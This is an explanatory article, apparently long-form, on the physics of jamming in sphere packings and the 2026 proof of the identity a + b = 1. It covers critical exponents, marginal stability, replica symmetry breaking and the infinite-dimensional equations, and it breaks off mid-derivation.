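# The 2026 proof of the jamming identity a + b = 1 by Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, with Claude

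## What jamming is and how physicists measure it

In June 2026 Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi, physicists at Sapienza University of Rome, released a proof that two numbers in the theory of jamming, a and b, add up to exactly 1. A journal published it in July. Parisi, Zamponi and three colleagues had found the sum numerically in 2014 but could not derive it from their equations. The key idea of the proof came from Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Parisi and Zamponi write in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (2026) that the model "essentially derived the proof by itself" in a conversation of 40 prompts. They then checked and edited the result.

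### Spheres in a box

Jamming occurs when a disordered collection of particles suddenly locks into a rigid solid. It happens in sand, foams and emulsions. In the August 2026 Physics World article *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, Zamponi suggests picturing a box of tennis balls that float without gravity or friction. When the box holds only a few balls, they fly about like atoms in a gas. Adding balls or inflating them makes each one hit its neighbours sooner. At some density, the balls are packed so tightly that none can move.

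The balls might instead settle into a denser, regular pattern called a crystal, like oranges on a market stall. Physicists compare packings by the packing fraction, the share of the box's volume that the spheres fill. The densest crystal reaches about 0.74. Bruinsma (2015) explains in *The simplest model of jamming*, a commentary on a research paper of the same title, that a loose random collection stops at about 0.64 when squeezed. One can build disordered packings with fractions in between by hand, but squeezing a loose random collection does not produce them.

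The jamming transition is the point at which a disordered packing becomes rigid as its density rises. In simulations, physicists can approach it from either side. They compress perfectly hard spheres, whose pressure grows without limit as the room between them vanishes, or they shrink overlapping soft spheres until the overlaps and the pressure reach zero together.

The jamming density can differ from 0.64. *Glass and Jamming Transitions* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2016), a review by the five physicists behind the 2014 result, stresses that it depends on how one prepares the packing. A denser starting liquid, slowly compressed, ends in a denser jammed solid. The final arrangement also differs with every compression, but a set of exponents stays the same from one packing to the next.

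### Power laws and critical exponents

Doubling the side of a square always quadruples its area. This is a power law with exponent 2. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Many quantities follow power laws close to a transition, and physicists call the powers critical exponents. They value these exponents because very different materials can share the same one.

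Three critical exponents matter for jamming. Their values below come from the theory of hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions.

The gap exponent α concerns spheres that almost touch. In a jammed packing each sphere presses on a few neighbours and narrowly misses others. Define the gap between two spheres as the distance between their surfaces divided by their diameter. For very small gaps,

density of gaps ∝ (gap)^(−α), with α = 0.41269...

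The density grows without limit as the gap goes to zero, so pairs that almost touch are unusually common. Suppose a packing contains 1,500 pairs of spheres that do not touch and whose gap is below one per cent of a diameter. About 100 of those pairs would have gaps below 0.01 per cent of a diameter, compared with 15 if gaps were spread evenly. Integrating the density shows that the number of pairs with gaps below a given size is proportional to that size raised to the power 1 − α, or about 0.587. Making the size a hundred times smaller therefore divides the count by 100^0.587, which is about 15.

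The force exponent θ concerns spheres that do touch. Some contacts carry a strong force and some hardly any, and

density of forces ∝ (force)^θ, with θ = 0.42311...

Here the power is positive, so very weak contacts are rare. At one hundredth of the force, the density is about one seventh as large.

The exponent κ describes the approach to jamming from below, when the spheres still have a little room. Each one rattles inside a cage that its neighbours form. The size of the cage shows in the mean square displacement, the squared distance that spheres wander over a long time, averaged over all of them. As the pressure climbs,

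mean square displacement ∝ (pressure)^(−κ), with κ = 1.41574...

In a packing near jamming, raising the pressure a hundredfold divides the squared displacement by nearly 700. The same increase would divide it by 100 in an ordinary glass and by 10,000 in a crystal, according to the exponents that Charbonneau and colleagues give.

For years, simulations gave values of θ anywhere between 0 and 0.42. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues (2014), in *Jamming Criticality Revealed by Removing Localized Buckling Excitations*, traced the disagreement to a small class of particles. In three dimensions a sphere needs at least four contacts to stay in place. Spheres with fewer, called "rattlers", are loose in the packing, and physicists leave them out of the count. A sphere with exactly four contacts may have three neighbours lying almost in one plane with its centre. The fourth contact then has very little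 force to balance, so it carries only a weak force. If that contact breaks, the sphere buckles back and forth through the plane while the rest of the packing hardly moves.

When the team separated the forces on spheres with this minimum number of contacts from all the others, each group followed a clean power law in two, three and four dimensions. The exponent was about 0.17 for the buckling group and about 0.42 for the rest. The theory's θ is the second exponent, which describes the contacts whose breaking sets the whole packing in motion.

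### Counting contacts

Counting contacts helps explain why a single one can matter to a whole packing. A packing of N spheres in d dimensions, leaving out the rattlers, has Nd degrees of freedom, because each sphere has d coordinates. Each contact imposes one condition, that the distance between the two centres equals the sum of the radii. James Clerk Maxwell observed that a structure can be rigid only if it has at least as many conditions as degrees of freedom. If each sphere has z contacts on average, the packing has Nz/2 contacts, since two spheres share each one. Setting Nz/2 equal to Nd gives the minimum, z = 2d, which is four contacts per disc in the plane and six per sphere in space.

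A packing is isostatic if it has just enough contacts to be rigid. Frictionless spheres at the jamming transition are isostatic to a precision that is rare in the physics of disorder. Charbonneau and colleagues count (N − 1)d + 1 contacts for N spheres in d dimensions, in a simulated box where a sphere leaving on one side re-enters on the other. For 1,000 spheres in three dimensions, that is 2,998 contacts.

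The forces must balance on every sphere. Because the whole packing can shift without changing, three of the 3,000 balance equations are redundant, which leaves 2,997 equations for 2,998 unknown forces. With one more unknown than equations, there is a single solution up to an overall factor, which corresponds to the pressure. The positions of the spheres alone therefore determine the pattern of forces.

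Opening one contact leaves 2,997 unknowns for 2,997 equations, and the only solution is that every force is zero, so the packing can no longer carry a load. It also gains a "soft mode", a collective motion that separates the opened pair and leaves all other contacts intact. The spheres can move this way with almost no energy until a small gap closes and a new contact replaces the lost one. The number of weak contacts, which open easily, must therefore be compatible with the number of small gaps, which stop the motion. The physicist Matthieu Wyart and his collaborators used this idea to derive an equation linking α and θ.

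The count holds for smooth, round particles, but real sand has friction and elongated grains. In the review *Jamming of Soft Particles*, van Hecke (2009) notes that friction and elongation shift the number of contacts away from the isostatic value in opposite directions.

### Why infinitely many dimensions

Counting explains why a jammed packing is fragile but does not give the value of α. That requires a theory of how the spheres arrange themselves, and the usual ways of building one fail. Theorists like to start with a case they can solve and then correct it step by step. For a thin gas they start with particles that never collide, and for a crystal they start with a perfect lattice. An amorphous solid has no such starting point, because its particles interact strongly and nobody knows beforehand where they will sit.

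The number of dimensions, d, can serve as a substitute. A sphere is well defined in d dimensions, where its centre has d coordinates and Pythagoras's theorem gives distances. Physicists solve the problem for infinite d and treat 1/d as a small correction.

The limit of very high dimension helps because two neighbours of the same sphere are almost never neighbours of each other. In ordinary space they often are, so a push on one sphere returns to it by many short routes, which together are too complicated to track. When those routes are rare, theorists can replace the surrounding spheres by their average effect, an approach called mean-field theory. This reduces the problem of N interacting spheres to that of a single variable in a random environment. Theorists adjust the statistics of the environment until they agree with the behaviour of the variable. Charbonneau, Kurchan, Parisi, Pierfrancesco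 Urbani and Zamponi completed the solution for jamming in a journal paper published in 2014. Its equations yield the three exponents a, b and c, from which α, θ and κ follow.

Nobody handles spheres in infinitely many dimensions, and for most transitions the exercise would have limited value below some threshold dimension. *How Generic are the Robust Theoretical Aspects of Jamming in Hard Sphere Models?* (2017) calls the agreement found for jamming "highly unusual", since critical exponents normally depend strongly on the dimension. The review by Charbonneau and colleagues and the buckling study together allow this comparison:

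| Exponent | Infinite dimensions | Simulations | Dimensions simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (small gaps) | 0.41269 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 2 to 12 |
| θ (weak forces, buckling group removed) | 0.42311 | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 2 to 4 |
| κ (room to move) | 1.41574 | 1.40 ± 0.04 | 3 to 8 |

An uncertainty of 0.04 is a tenth of α, so α could still drift modestly with dimension within these figures. Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues ran a sharper test in *Finite-size effects in the microscopic critical properties of jammed configurations* (2020). They generated packings with millions of spheres in total and checked whether the theoretical exponents describe the data at every system size. In three dimensions, the forces followed the predicted law over at least three powers of ten, and the gaps, once corrected for system size, followed theirs over almost seven. The results were the same whichever side the packings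 had approached jamming from.

The test can also detect disagreement with the theory, since slightly uneven spheres on a crystal lattice gave a gap exponent near 0.33, clearly different from the predicted value. The evidence in two dimensions is a little weaker, because the gap data lined up well only after the team added a logarithmic correction with a fitted parameter. They had expected such a correction, since two appears to be the lowest dimension in which mean-field exponents hold for jamming.

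To explain why the agreement extends to such low dimensions, the 2017 paper proposes that the terms neglected by the infinite-dimensional theory become unimportant near jamming for hard spheres, and that they return once the spheres soften. The theory also contains no rattlers or bucklers, whose share of the packing falls exponentially as the dimension rises, so simulators must remove them before comparing their results with it. Still, there is strong numerical evidence for taking the infinite-dimensional exponents seriously in real sphere packings.

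### Replica symmetry breaking

The five physicists solved the infinite-dimensional problem with a method that Parisi had devised for another kind of disordered system, the spin glass. Spin glasses are magnetic alloys in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet and the pulls between atoms conflict at random. No arrangement of the magnets satisfies all the pulls, but a great many come about equally close to doing so. Between 1979 and 1983 Parisi worked out how these arrangements relate to one another.

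The method compares several copies, or replicas, of the same sample, all with the same random pulls. Each copy settles by itself, and physicists then measure how much each pair differs. If all pairs differ by the same amount, the copies are interchangeable, and the system is replica symmetric. If some pairs are more alike than others, the copies have settled into different states, and the symmetry is broken.

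In the simplest form of replica symmetry breaking, two copies are one distance apart if they are in the same state and another if they are in different states. Parisi found that spin glasses require infinitely many distances, arranged like a family tree, a structure called full replica symmetry breaking. States form clusters, which form larger clusters, through a continuous range of levels. Among any three states, the two largest distances are equal, just as two sisters are equally distant from a cousin.

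The derivation was so unorthodox that many physicists doubted it at first, but the mathematicians Francesco Guerra and Michel Talagrand later proved the resulting formula. In 2021 Parisi received half of the Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering "the interplay of disorder and fluctuations in physical systems".

Hard spheres in infinite dimension reach the same structure in stages. At low density they form a liquid, and any arrangement can evolve into any other. When compressed, the liquid becomes a glass. The possible arrangements split into separate basins, and the system stays in one of them. Under further compression that basin breaks up into smaller basins, which break up in turn. Physicists call the onset of this splitting the Gardner transition, after Elizabeth Gardner, who described it in spin glasses. In *The simplest model of jamming*, Franz and Parisi (2015) describe cages that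 keep splitting into smaller cages until the pressure becomes infinite, which is the jamming point.

Calculating the critical exponents requires every level of the hierarchy. An earlier solution of the sphere problem stopped at one step of symmetry breaking. *Exact theory of dense amorphous hard spheres in high dimension III* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2013) reports that this solution missed the exponents, but that the full version yields them and also predicts that jammed packings are isostatic.

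States in this regime are marginally stable, meaning they are stable but exactly at the edge of instability. "Marginal" here describes phase space, the landscape of possible arrangements. A jammed packing that would stop being rigid if it lost a single contact is also marginal, but as a mechanical structure. The physical question behind a + b = 1 is whether these two kinds of marginality are the same.

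### Jamming as constraint satisfaction

Nothing so far depends much on the particles being spheres. The box can be treated as a puzzle in which the variables are the spheres' coordinates and each pair of spheres adds one constraint, that the two may not overlap. A thousand spheres in three dimensions have 3,000 variables and 499,500 constraints. Computer scientists call such puzzles constraint satisfaction problems. A puzzle is satisfiable if it has at least one solution, and adding constraints eventually makes it unsatisfiable.

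Franz, Parisi and colleagues (2017), in *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems*, identify jamming with the threshold between those two conditions. Because the variables are continuous, positions can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The volume of allowed arrangements can therefore shrink smoothly to zero, and power laws can appear as it gets close to zero.

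The perceptron, an early model of machine learning, is the simplest puzzle of this kind that jams as spheres do. It sorts patterns into two classes using N adjustable weights. The weights are the variables, and each pattern it must classify correctly is a constraint. Franz and Parisi begin with an equivalent picture in which a single particle moves on the surface of a sphere in N dimensions. Obstacles are scattered at random over the surface, and the particle must keep a set distance from each, so every obstacle rules out a round cap. As the caps grow or multiply, the free region shrinks to a point, and the particle is jammed.

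How the particle jams depends on the size of the caps. If each cap covers more than half of the surface, it leaves a smaller cap free, and the overlap of any number of these free caps is a single convex region, with no holes or dents. The particle then jams with fewer than N contacts, and the density of gaps stays finite as the gap goes to zero. If each cap covers less than half of the surface, it makes a hole in the free region, and enough holes can cut that region into separate pieces. Replica symmetry then breaks, and the particle jams with exactly N contacts. In this case α and θ are 0.41269 and 0.42311, the same as for hard spheres.

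It is surprising, as Franz and Parisi say, that a lone particle among fixed obstacles has the same exponents as a box of spheres. Their calculation shows that this happens because both problems reduce to the same equations close to jamming. Simulations of the perceptron agree less closely with the theory. Kallus (2015), in *Scaling collapse at the jamming transition*, measured a gap exponent of 0.404 ± 0.004 and a force exponent of 0.451 ± 0.006. He considers these a match for sphere packings, and they are close to the values from simulations of packings. By his own error bar, though, the force exponent is more than four standard errors above the theoretical value. Small systems distort these distributions, so the discrepancy is probably due to an underestimated error rather than a flaw in the theory.

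Franz and Parisi also used the model to separate isostaticity from the splitting of the free region, two properties that always occur together in sphere packings. They altered the constraints so that the free region stayed convex for all parameters. The altered system was still isostatic at jamming, with exactly as many contacts as degrees of freedom, and still marginally stable, but replica symmetry held and the density of small gaps showed no power law. Isostaticity is therefore not enough to produce the exponents, and the splitting of the free region seems to be needed as well. Bruinsma concluded that physicists should replace isostaticity with replica symmetry breaking as the criterion for jamming. The calculation does not go that far, since every case in the paper that shows the power laws is also isostatic.

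## 2012–2014: a relation derived from mechanical stability

In *Stability at Random Close Packing*, Wyart (2012) asked whether a packing survives the opening of its weakest contact, and turned the idea that small gaps must compensate for weak contacts into a formula. The journal version is titled *Marginal stability constrains force and pair distributions at random close packing*. Wyart, then at New York University, argued from force balance, Pythagoras's theorem and a few assumptions about how the spheres move, without using replicas or infinite dimensions.

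### Opening one contact

N hard, frictionless spheres of diameter σ sit in a box whose walls press inward with pressure p. Hard spheres store no elastic energy, so the only relevant energy is p times the box's volume V. The packing is stable if no rearrangement lets the box shrink.

Now push one touching pair apart by a small distance s and keep every other contact closed. Because the packing is isostatic, the other spheres can respond in only one way, which is the soft mode of that contact. Wyart calculated how the volume changes along it:

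p × (change in V) = f s − A N⟨f⟩ s²/σ

Here f is the force the contact carried before it opened, ⟨f⟩ is the average contact force, and A is a number of order one.

The first term follows from force balance. Separating the pair moves the walls outward, and the work against the pressure is f s. Opening a contact therefore always enlarges the packing at first, but only slightly if the contact is weak.

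The second term comes from Pythagoras's theorem. As the soft mode proceeds, touching spheres throughout the packing slide sideways past each other. To stay in contact, they must move closer along the line that originally joined their centres. Each of the roughly N contacts contributes a shortening of about s²/σ, and together these shortenings let the box shrink.

The second term catches up with the first at

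s* = (f/⟨f⟩) × σ/(A N)

where the volume is back at its starting value. If the pair can open further than s*, the spheres reach a denser arrangement, so the original packing was not stable. To prevent this, a small gap elsewhere must close before the opening reaches s*.

### Counting forces and gaps

The weakest contact is the most dangerous one, because its s* is the shortest. If the density of forces grows as f^θ, the fraction of contacts with a force below f grows as (f/⟨f⟩)^(1+θ). The weakest of roughly N contacts lies where that fraction is about 1/N, which gives

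weakest force ~ ⟨f⟩ N^(−1/(1+θ))
shortest s* ~ σ N^(−1−1/(1+θ))

The same count for the gaps, whose density goes as (gap)^(−α), gives

smallest gap ~ σ N^(−1/(1−α))

Neighbouring spheres move relative to each other by about s everywhere in the packing, so the first gap closes when s is about as large as the smallest gap. For a large packing to be stable, the smallest gap must not exceed the shortest s*. This requires 1/(1−α) ≥ 1 + 1/(1+θ), which rearranges to

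α ≥ 1/(2+θ)

If θ = 0.423 and constants of order one are ignored, the weakest contact in a packing of 1,000 spheres carries about 1/130 of the average force, and opening it by eight millionths of a diameter is enough for the packing to give way. With α = 0.413, the smallest gap is the same size as that opening. If α were 0.3, the smallest gap would be about seven times too wide, and with a million spheres it would be 44 times too wide. Because the mismatch keeps growing with N, the ignored constants could not make up for it.

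### From a bound to an equality

Wyart derives the bound by assuming that the forces are independent of one another and that soft modes extend through the whole packing, which earlier simulations and theory support. There is less support for his assumption that the soft modes of the weakest contacts also extend this far. If those modes were smaller than typical ones, with a mean squared displacement proportional to f^δ, the bound would loosen to α ≥ (1 − δ/2)/(2 + θ − δ/2).

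The equality α = 1/(2 + θ) also requires assuming that packings saturate the bound, meaning that they sit exactly at it. Wyart based this assumption on how packings form. Suppose a packing violates the bound and its weakest contact opens. By the time the first gap closes, the pair is far beyond s*, and the new contact carries a force much larger than the weakest ones in the packing. This changes the other contact forces by random amounts of similar size. Many weak contacts would then need a negative force to stay closed. Hard spheres cannot pull on each other, so these contacts open, others form, and an avalanche rearranges the whole packing. Avalanches continue until the bound holds. After that, nothing drives the packing much further, so it should come to rest at the edge of instability.

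This is plausible but not a derivation. The data available at the time could not settle the question either, because the one accurate value of θ that Wyart could cite, 0.2, came from packings in which nobody had measured α.

Müller and Wyart (2014), in *Marginal Stability in Structural, Spin and Electron Glasses*, added an argument that the bound is saturated in packings under a slowly changing load. If it were not saturated, contacts would open one at a time. Müller and Wyart estimated how much extra load opens one contact and how far the packing deforms when it does. They assumed that the total deformation does not depend on N, but single openings would add up to only about 1/N of it. Contacts must therefore open in large avalanches, which happens only at the edge of stability. They called this a proof, though it relies on scaling estimates and covers only packings under such a load. Their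 review also includes a counterexample from models of foams and metallic glasses under shear, where the corresponding exponent must be at least 0 but simulations give about 0.35 in three dimensions. Saturation therefore has to be checked for each system.

### Extended and localized excitations

Early measurements of α fell slightly short of the bound. In *Universal microstructure and mechanical stability of jammed packings* (2012), Charbonneau, Corwin and colleagues simulated packings in three to ten dimensions. For compressed hard spheres, they found α = 0.42 ± 0.02 and θ = 0.28 ± 0.03, where the bound requires α to be at least 0.44. For soft spheres, they found α = 0.39 ± 0.01 and θ = 0.42 ± 0.02, where the bound requires at least 0.41. It was also odd that θ depended so much on how the packings were prepared when α hardly did.

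In *Low-energy non-linear excitations in sphere packings* (2013), Lerner, Düring and Wyart found that two kinds of weak contact contribute to the force distribution. They generated about 14,500 jammed packings of 125 to 2,000 spheres and studied the soft modes of their contacts. The force on a contact equals the pressure times the rate at which the volume grows as the contact opens, so a contact is weak if opening it barely increases the volume. In an extended excitation, spheres throughout the packing move about as far as the opened pair, but the motion happens to leave the volume almost unchanged. In a localized excitation, which is the buckling motion described earlier, distant spheres barely move.

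Extended and localized contacts have separate force exponents. Wyart's bound applies to extended contacts, whose exponent is the θ of the relation. The exponent for localized contacts is θ_loc. When a localized contact opens, few spheres slide past each other, so the term that shrinks the volume loses its factor N, and the pair can open much further than for an extended contact before the packing gives way. But distant spheres move only a small fraction of s, so the pair must also open further before a gap closes. Together these changes give a second bound, α ≥ (1 − θ_loc)/2.

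The simulations gave θ ≈ 0.44, θ_loc ≈ 0.17 and α ≈ 0.38. With these values of θ and θ_loc, both bounds require α to be at least about 0.41, and Lerner and colleagues attribute the small shortfall to numerical error. Their better evidence for saturation comes from testing the contacts one by one. In a typical packing, about two contacts would lead to a denser arrangement if opened, and the fraction of such contacts fell as 1/N. If the bounds were not saturated, large packings would have no such contacts.

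The two equalities leave one of the three exponents free. Lerner and colleagues ended by asking what fixes α. The 2014 theory later gave its value in infinite dimensions.

### The exponent for room to move

A second stability argument gives κ. DeGiuli, Lerner and colleagues (2014), in *The force distribution affects vibrational properties in hard sphere glasses*, treated the packing as a network of springs. Below jamming, neighbouring spheres collide repeatedly, and a pair with mean gap h repels with an average force k_BT/h, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The stiffness of this contact is k_BT/h², which grows as the square of the force, so weak contacts act as very soft springs.

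Let ε be the typical gap divided by the diameter, which shrinks as 1/pressure. The derivation then has four steps:

1. Imagine cutting the softest springs, a fraction q of the total. Just below jamming the network has slightly more contacts than it needs. If q somewhat exceeds this surplus, the cut creates a number of soft modes proportional to qN.
2. In the uncut network, only the soft springs resist these motions. A fraction q of the forces lies below q^(1/(1+θ)) of the typical force, so the cut springs have a stiffness of about K₀ = K q^(2/(1+θ)), where K is the typical stiffness. Each motion has a stiffness of about q K₀.
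3. Compression works against this, because spheres under pressure tend to slip sideways past each other. It lowers the stiffness by about ε K. Stability therefore requires q^((3+θ)/(1+θ)) to be at least of order ε. DeGiuli and colleagues assume that the packing sits at this limit, which fixes q.
4. Heat shakes each motion by an amount inversely proportional to its stiffness. Summing over all of them gives a mean square displacement of about k_BT/K₀, which is proportional to ε² × ε^(−2/(3+θ)).

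Since ε shrinks as 1/pressure, the result is

κ = 2 − 2/(3+θ)

Without the correction, κ would be 2, the value for a crystal. The correction comes from the soft collective motions. An earlier version of the theory ignored the differences in stiffness between contacts and predicted κ = 1.5. With θ = 0.42311, the new formula gives 1.41574, which is closer to the value from simulations. Only extended contacts enter the formula, because cutting localized ones produces stiffer motions.

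Eliminating θ between the two relations gives κ = 2/(1+α), which links two quantities that experimenters can measure separately. The team also tested the spring picture on 4,096 simulated discs at very high pressure. The number of vibrations per unit of frequency rose slowly as frequency fell, with a slope close to the predicted −0.17. However, the team wanted larger simulations in three dimensions.

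The exponents of the 2014 theory satisfy both relations to the available precision, provided its single force exponent is taken to be the one for extended contacts. DeGiuli and colleagues therefore suggested that localized excitations disappear in infinite dimensions. A sphere with very many contacts is unlikely to have the nearly flat arrangement of neighbours that lets it buckle. Parisi and Zamponi describe the two relations as independent mechanical predictions, which their theory reproduces if a + b = 1.

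### Separating the contacts in simulations

If localized contacts exist, they should dominate at the weakest forces, and the overall exponent should be θ_loc in every finite dimension. But in simulations the overall exponent was about 0.18 in two dimensions and rose with the dimension. In three dimensions it also varied with details of the system. DeGiuli and colleagues found 0.17 ± 0.02 for a mixture of two sphere sizes but about 0.22 for equal spheres.

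Charbonneau and colleagues explained the drift in their 2014 buckling study. With the theoretical α = 0.41269, the two equalities give θ = 0.42311 and θ_loc = 0.17462. The measured force distribution is a weighted sum of the two power laws, and the weight of the localized part falls exponentially with the dimension. If the prefactors are equal and a tenth of the forces belong to the localized part, the smaller exponent dominates only below about 1/7,000 of the typical force. If the share is one hundredth, the threshold drops to about one part in 100 million. A fit over the forces that a simulation can resolve therefore gives a value between the two exponents.

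The team could separate the two parts just by counting each sphere's contacts, without following any soft modes. They used about 100 packings each in three and four dimensions, starting from 16,384 spheres, and 100 mixtures of 4,096 discs in two dimensions.

The forces are very sensitive to the number of contacts, so the team kept only packings that were exactly isostatic. More than two-thirds met this condition in three and four dimensions, but only about a quarter did in two. Some earlier simulations had been less strict. The team also needed extreme precision, because the smallest gap in a four-dimensional packing of this size is about a billionth of a diameter and is easily mistaken for a contact.

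The exponents of about 0.17 and 0.42 for the two groups are predictions. The data agree with the predicted slopes, but the study gives no fitted exponents or error bars, so it is unclear how large a deviation it could have detected. In two dimensions, however, the result for the group without bucklers matches what Lerner and colleagues found by a different method, using the soft modes themselves. The study also found that, around spheres with the minimum number of contacts, flatter arrangements of neighbours went with weaker forces, as the buckling explanation requires.

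In *Experimental observations of marginal criticality in granular materials* (2022), Wang, Shang and colleagues measured forces and gaps in laboratory packings of photoelastic discs, which reveal their internal stress under polarised light. They found θ = 0.44 ± 0.02 and α = 0.43 ± 0.03, in agreement with both the mechanical relation and the infinite-dimensional values. When they sheared the packings back and forth towards the point of yielding, both exponents changed substantially but continued to satisfy the relation. The relation therefore seems to hold more widely than the values of α and θ that the theory predicts.

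## 2014: the infinite-dimensional theory and the unexplained sum a + b = 1

Wyart's relations connect α, θ and κ, but the value of one of them has to come from elsewhere. The 2014 theory gives all three without considering what happens when a contact opens. Charbonneau and colleagues write down the entropy of many copies of a packing in infinitely many dimensions, find the arrangement of copies that makes it stationary, and follow the solution to infinite pressure. Close to jamming, the calculation reduces to two functions of one variable, J(t) and p₁(t), and three numbers, a, b and c.

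### From copies of a packing to a hierarchy

The calculation uses m copies of a system of hard spheres, with each sphere staying close to its copies. The distance between two copies of the system is the mean squared displacement between matching spheres, scaled so that it stays finite as the dimension grows. In ordinary space the entropy is an infinite series in powers of the density, but in infinitely many dimensions only the first two terms remain, so the five physicists could write the entropy exactly as a function of the distances between copies. The correct distances make the entropy stationary, meaning that a small change in any of them leaves it the same to first order.

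If all the distances are equal, the result is the older one-step solution. The 2014 paper instead uses k nested levels of groups and lets k go to infinity. The distances then form a continuous function Δ(y), where y runs from 1 for the widest clusters to 1/m for the tightest. Although m starts as a whole number, the replica method treats it as a continuous quantity that can go to zero. The pressure is proportional to 1/m, so jamming is the limit in which m goes to zero and y has no upper bound.

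The continuous hierarchy is essential. With any finite number of levels, the cage size would shrink as 1/pressure, so κ would equal 1, and the density of forces would not vanish at zero force.

A shorter companion paper, *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (Charbonneau, Kurchan and colleagues, 2014), tested the hierarchy in simulations. They compressed a glass configuration 100 times independently to very high pressure and compared the resulting networks of contacts. The higher the pressure of the starting configuration, the more alike the networks were, as one would expect if basins keep splitting under compression. If a glass were a single smooth basin, the starting configuration would already determine which spheres end up touching.

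### Gaps as random walkers

At each level of the hierarchy, a sphere has a reference position, and the finer levels describe how the sphere is scattered around it. The gap h between two spheres is defined so that the distance between their reference positions is the diameter times (1 + h/d). This gap can be negative because spheres placed at their reference positions may overlap, even though the actual spheres never do.

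The theory uses two functions of y and h. P̂(y, h) is a weighted density of pairs with gap h at level y, and ĵ(y, h) is a correction to the logarithm of the chance that such a pair avoids overlapping. The equation for ĵ is solved from the tightest clusters outwards, and the equation for P̂ from the widest inwards. Both equations contain a function γ(y), computed from Δ(y). Parisi had found an equation of the same kind for spin glasses. The ban on overlaps adds a step at h = 0.

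Charbonneau and colleagues look for a solution in which Δ(y) falls as y^(−κ) when y is large. Then γ(y) falls as γ∞ y^(−c), where γ∞ is a constant and

c = κ − 1

Since y stops at 1/m, which is proportional to the pressure, the size of the smallest cages scales as (pressure)^(−κ). This is therefore the exponent κ that simulators measure.

The equation for P̂ has the form of an equation for a crowd of random walkers, with h as their position and y as time. Walkers at negative h drift towards zero, and their distance from it shrinks as y^(−c). Walkers at positive h hardly drift. All of them also diffuse, with a diffusion coefficient proportional to y^(−c−2). While y doubles, diffusion spreads them over a squared distance of about y × y^(−c−2), or y^(−(1+c)). Around h = 0 there is therefore a narrow region of width y^(−b), with

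b = (1 + c)/2

This relation comes directly from the form of the equations, and the 2014 paper proves it. Because c is less than 1, b is larger than c, and the region is much narrower than the crowd drifting in from the left. The density takes a different form on each scale:

- For negative h of order y^(−c), P̂ ≈ y^c p₀(h y^c).
- For h of order y^(−b) on either side of zero, P̂ ≈ y^a p₁(h y^b).
- For positive h much larger than y^(−b), P̂ ≈ p₂(h).

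The middle range is the "matching region", because p₁ must join smoothly onto p₀ on the left and p₂ on the right. Joining them gives the values of α and θ.

On the right, the matching region shrinks as y grows and leaves walkers behind. At a distance h, it leaves the density it had when its own width was h. At that moment y was h^(−1/b), so the density was y^a = h^(−a/b). Small gaps between spheres follow this law, so

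α = a/b

On the left, −h is proportional to the force that a contact will carry. Walkers that stray across zero stop drifting back, which thins out the crowd just to the left of zero and makes weak forces rare. There p₀ vanishes as the power θ of its argument. At the edge of the matching region, where |h| is y^(−b), the left-hand form gives a density of y^c × y^(−(b−c)θ). This must equal y^a, and so

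θ = (c − a)/(b − c)

The function p₀ depends on the walkers' whole history, and no scaling argument can determine it. The function p₁ and the exponents do not depend on that history, so differently prepared packings share the same α and θ.

### The non-linear equation for J

Inside the matching region, the natural variable is t = h y^b/√γ∞. Substituting ĵ = −(c/2y) J(t) removes y from the equation for ĵ and leaves

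(c/2) J″ = (−b + cH) t J′ + J − H + (c²/4)(J′)²

with J(−∞) = 1 and J(+∞) = 0. Primes denote derivatives with respect to t, and H(t) is the step function, equal to 1 for t below 0 and to 0 for t above 0.

If only J − H were present, J would be the sharp step H. The J″ term comes from diffusion and smooths the step. The term −b t J′ appears because t is a stretched coordinate, so a fixed h moves to larger t as y grows. The drift towards zero contributes cH t J′, which acts only at negative t. The squared term makes the equation non-linear and has a counterpart in Parisi's equation for spin glasses.

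Charbonneau and colleagues solved the equation with a shooting method. They guessed the values at a starting point, integrated the equation, and corrected the guess until J reached the right limit at each end. This gives the physical J for any chosen c between 0 and 1.

### The linear equation for p₁

The same substitution in the equation for P̂ gives

(c/2) p₁″ = (a − cH) p₁ + (b − cH) t p₁′ − (c²/2)(p₁′J′ + p₁J″)

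The term with p₁″ is again diffusion. The terms a p₁ and b t p₁′ come from the changing scale, since the density in the region grows as y^a while the region's width shrinks as y^(−b). The two terms with cH are the drift at negative t. The last bracket is the derivative of p₁J′ and describes an extra drift caused by J. J therefore affects p₁, but p₁ does not appear in the equation for J.

The solution must grow as |t|^θ on the far left and fall as t^(−α) on the far right. For most values of a, no solution does both. At each end, one solution of the equation behaves as a power of |t| and another grows roughly as the exponential of t². Choosing the starting slope can remove the exponential growth at one end, but removing it at the other also requires adjusting a. In this sense a is an eigenvalue, a number for which an equation has an acceptable solution, much as a string fixed at both ends vibrates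 only at certain frequencies.

The equation may have several eigenvalues at the same c. The physical eigenvalue is the one whose p₁ is positive everywhere, because p₁ comes from a probability. Charbonneau and colleagues found it by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval containing a. The result is a function a(c).

### Marginal stability fixes c

So far c can take any value between 0 and 1, and each value has its own b and a. The remaining condition comes from the stability of the replica solution.

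The entropy is stationary with respect to the distances between copies, so a small change in those distances affects it only at second order. The second derivatives form the stability matrix, whose eigenvalues measure the response to different patterns of change. The replicon is the eigenvalue for changes in the distances within the tightest clusters. If it is zero, such changes leave the entropy unchanged at second order, and the solution is marginally stable. Marginal stability makes a glass respond abruptly to even infinitesimal perturbations, as *Numerical study of the microscopic structure of jammed systems* (2021) describes.

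To write the replicon compactly, define

F(y, h) = H(h) − γ(y) ĵ″(y, h)

where the primes on ĵ are derivatives with respect to h. In the matching region F becomes a function of t alone:

f(t) = H(t) + (c/2) J″(t)

This function falls from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right. It is continuous at t = 0 because the jump in J″ there cancels the step in H.

Let φ̂ be the packing fraction multiplied by 2^d/d. The replicon is proportional to

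1 − (φ̂/2) ∫ e^h P̂ F² dh

evaluated at the tightest level, y = 1/m. The 2014 paper shows that this expression is zero, and then obtains the condition on c, as follows:

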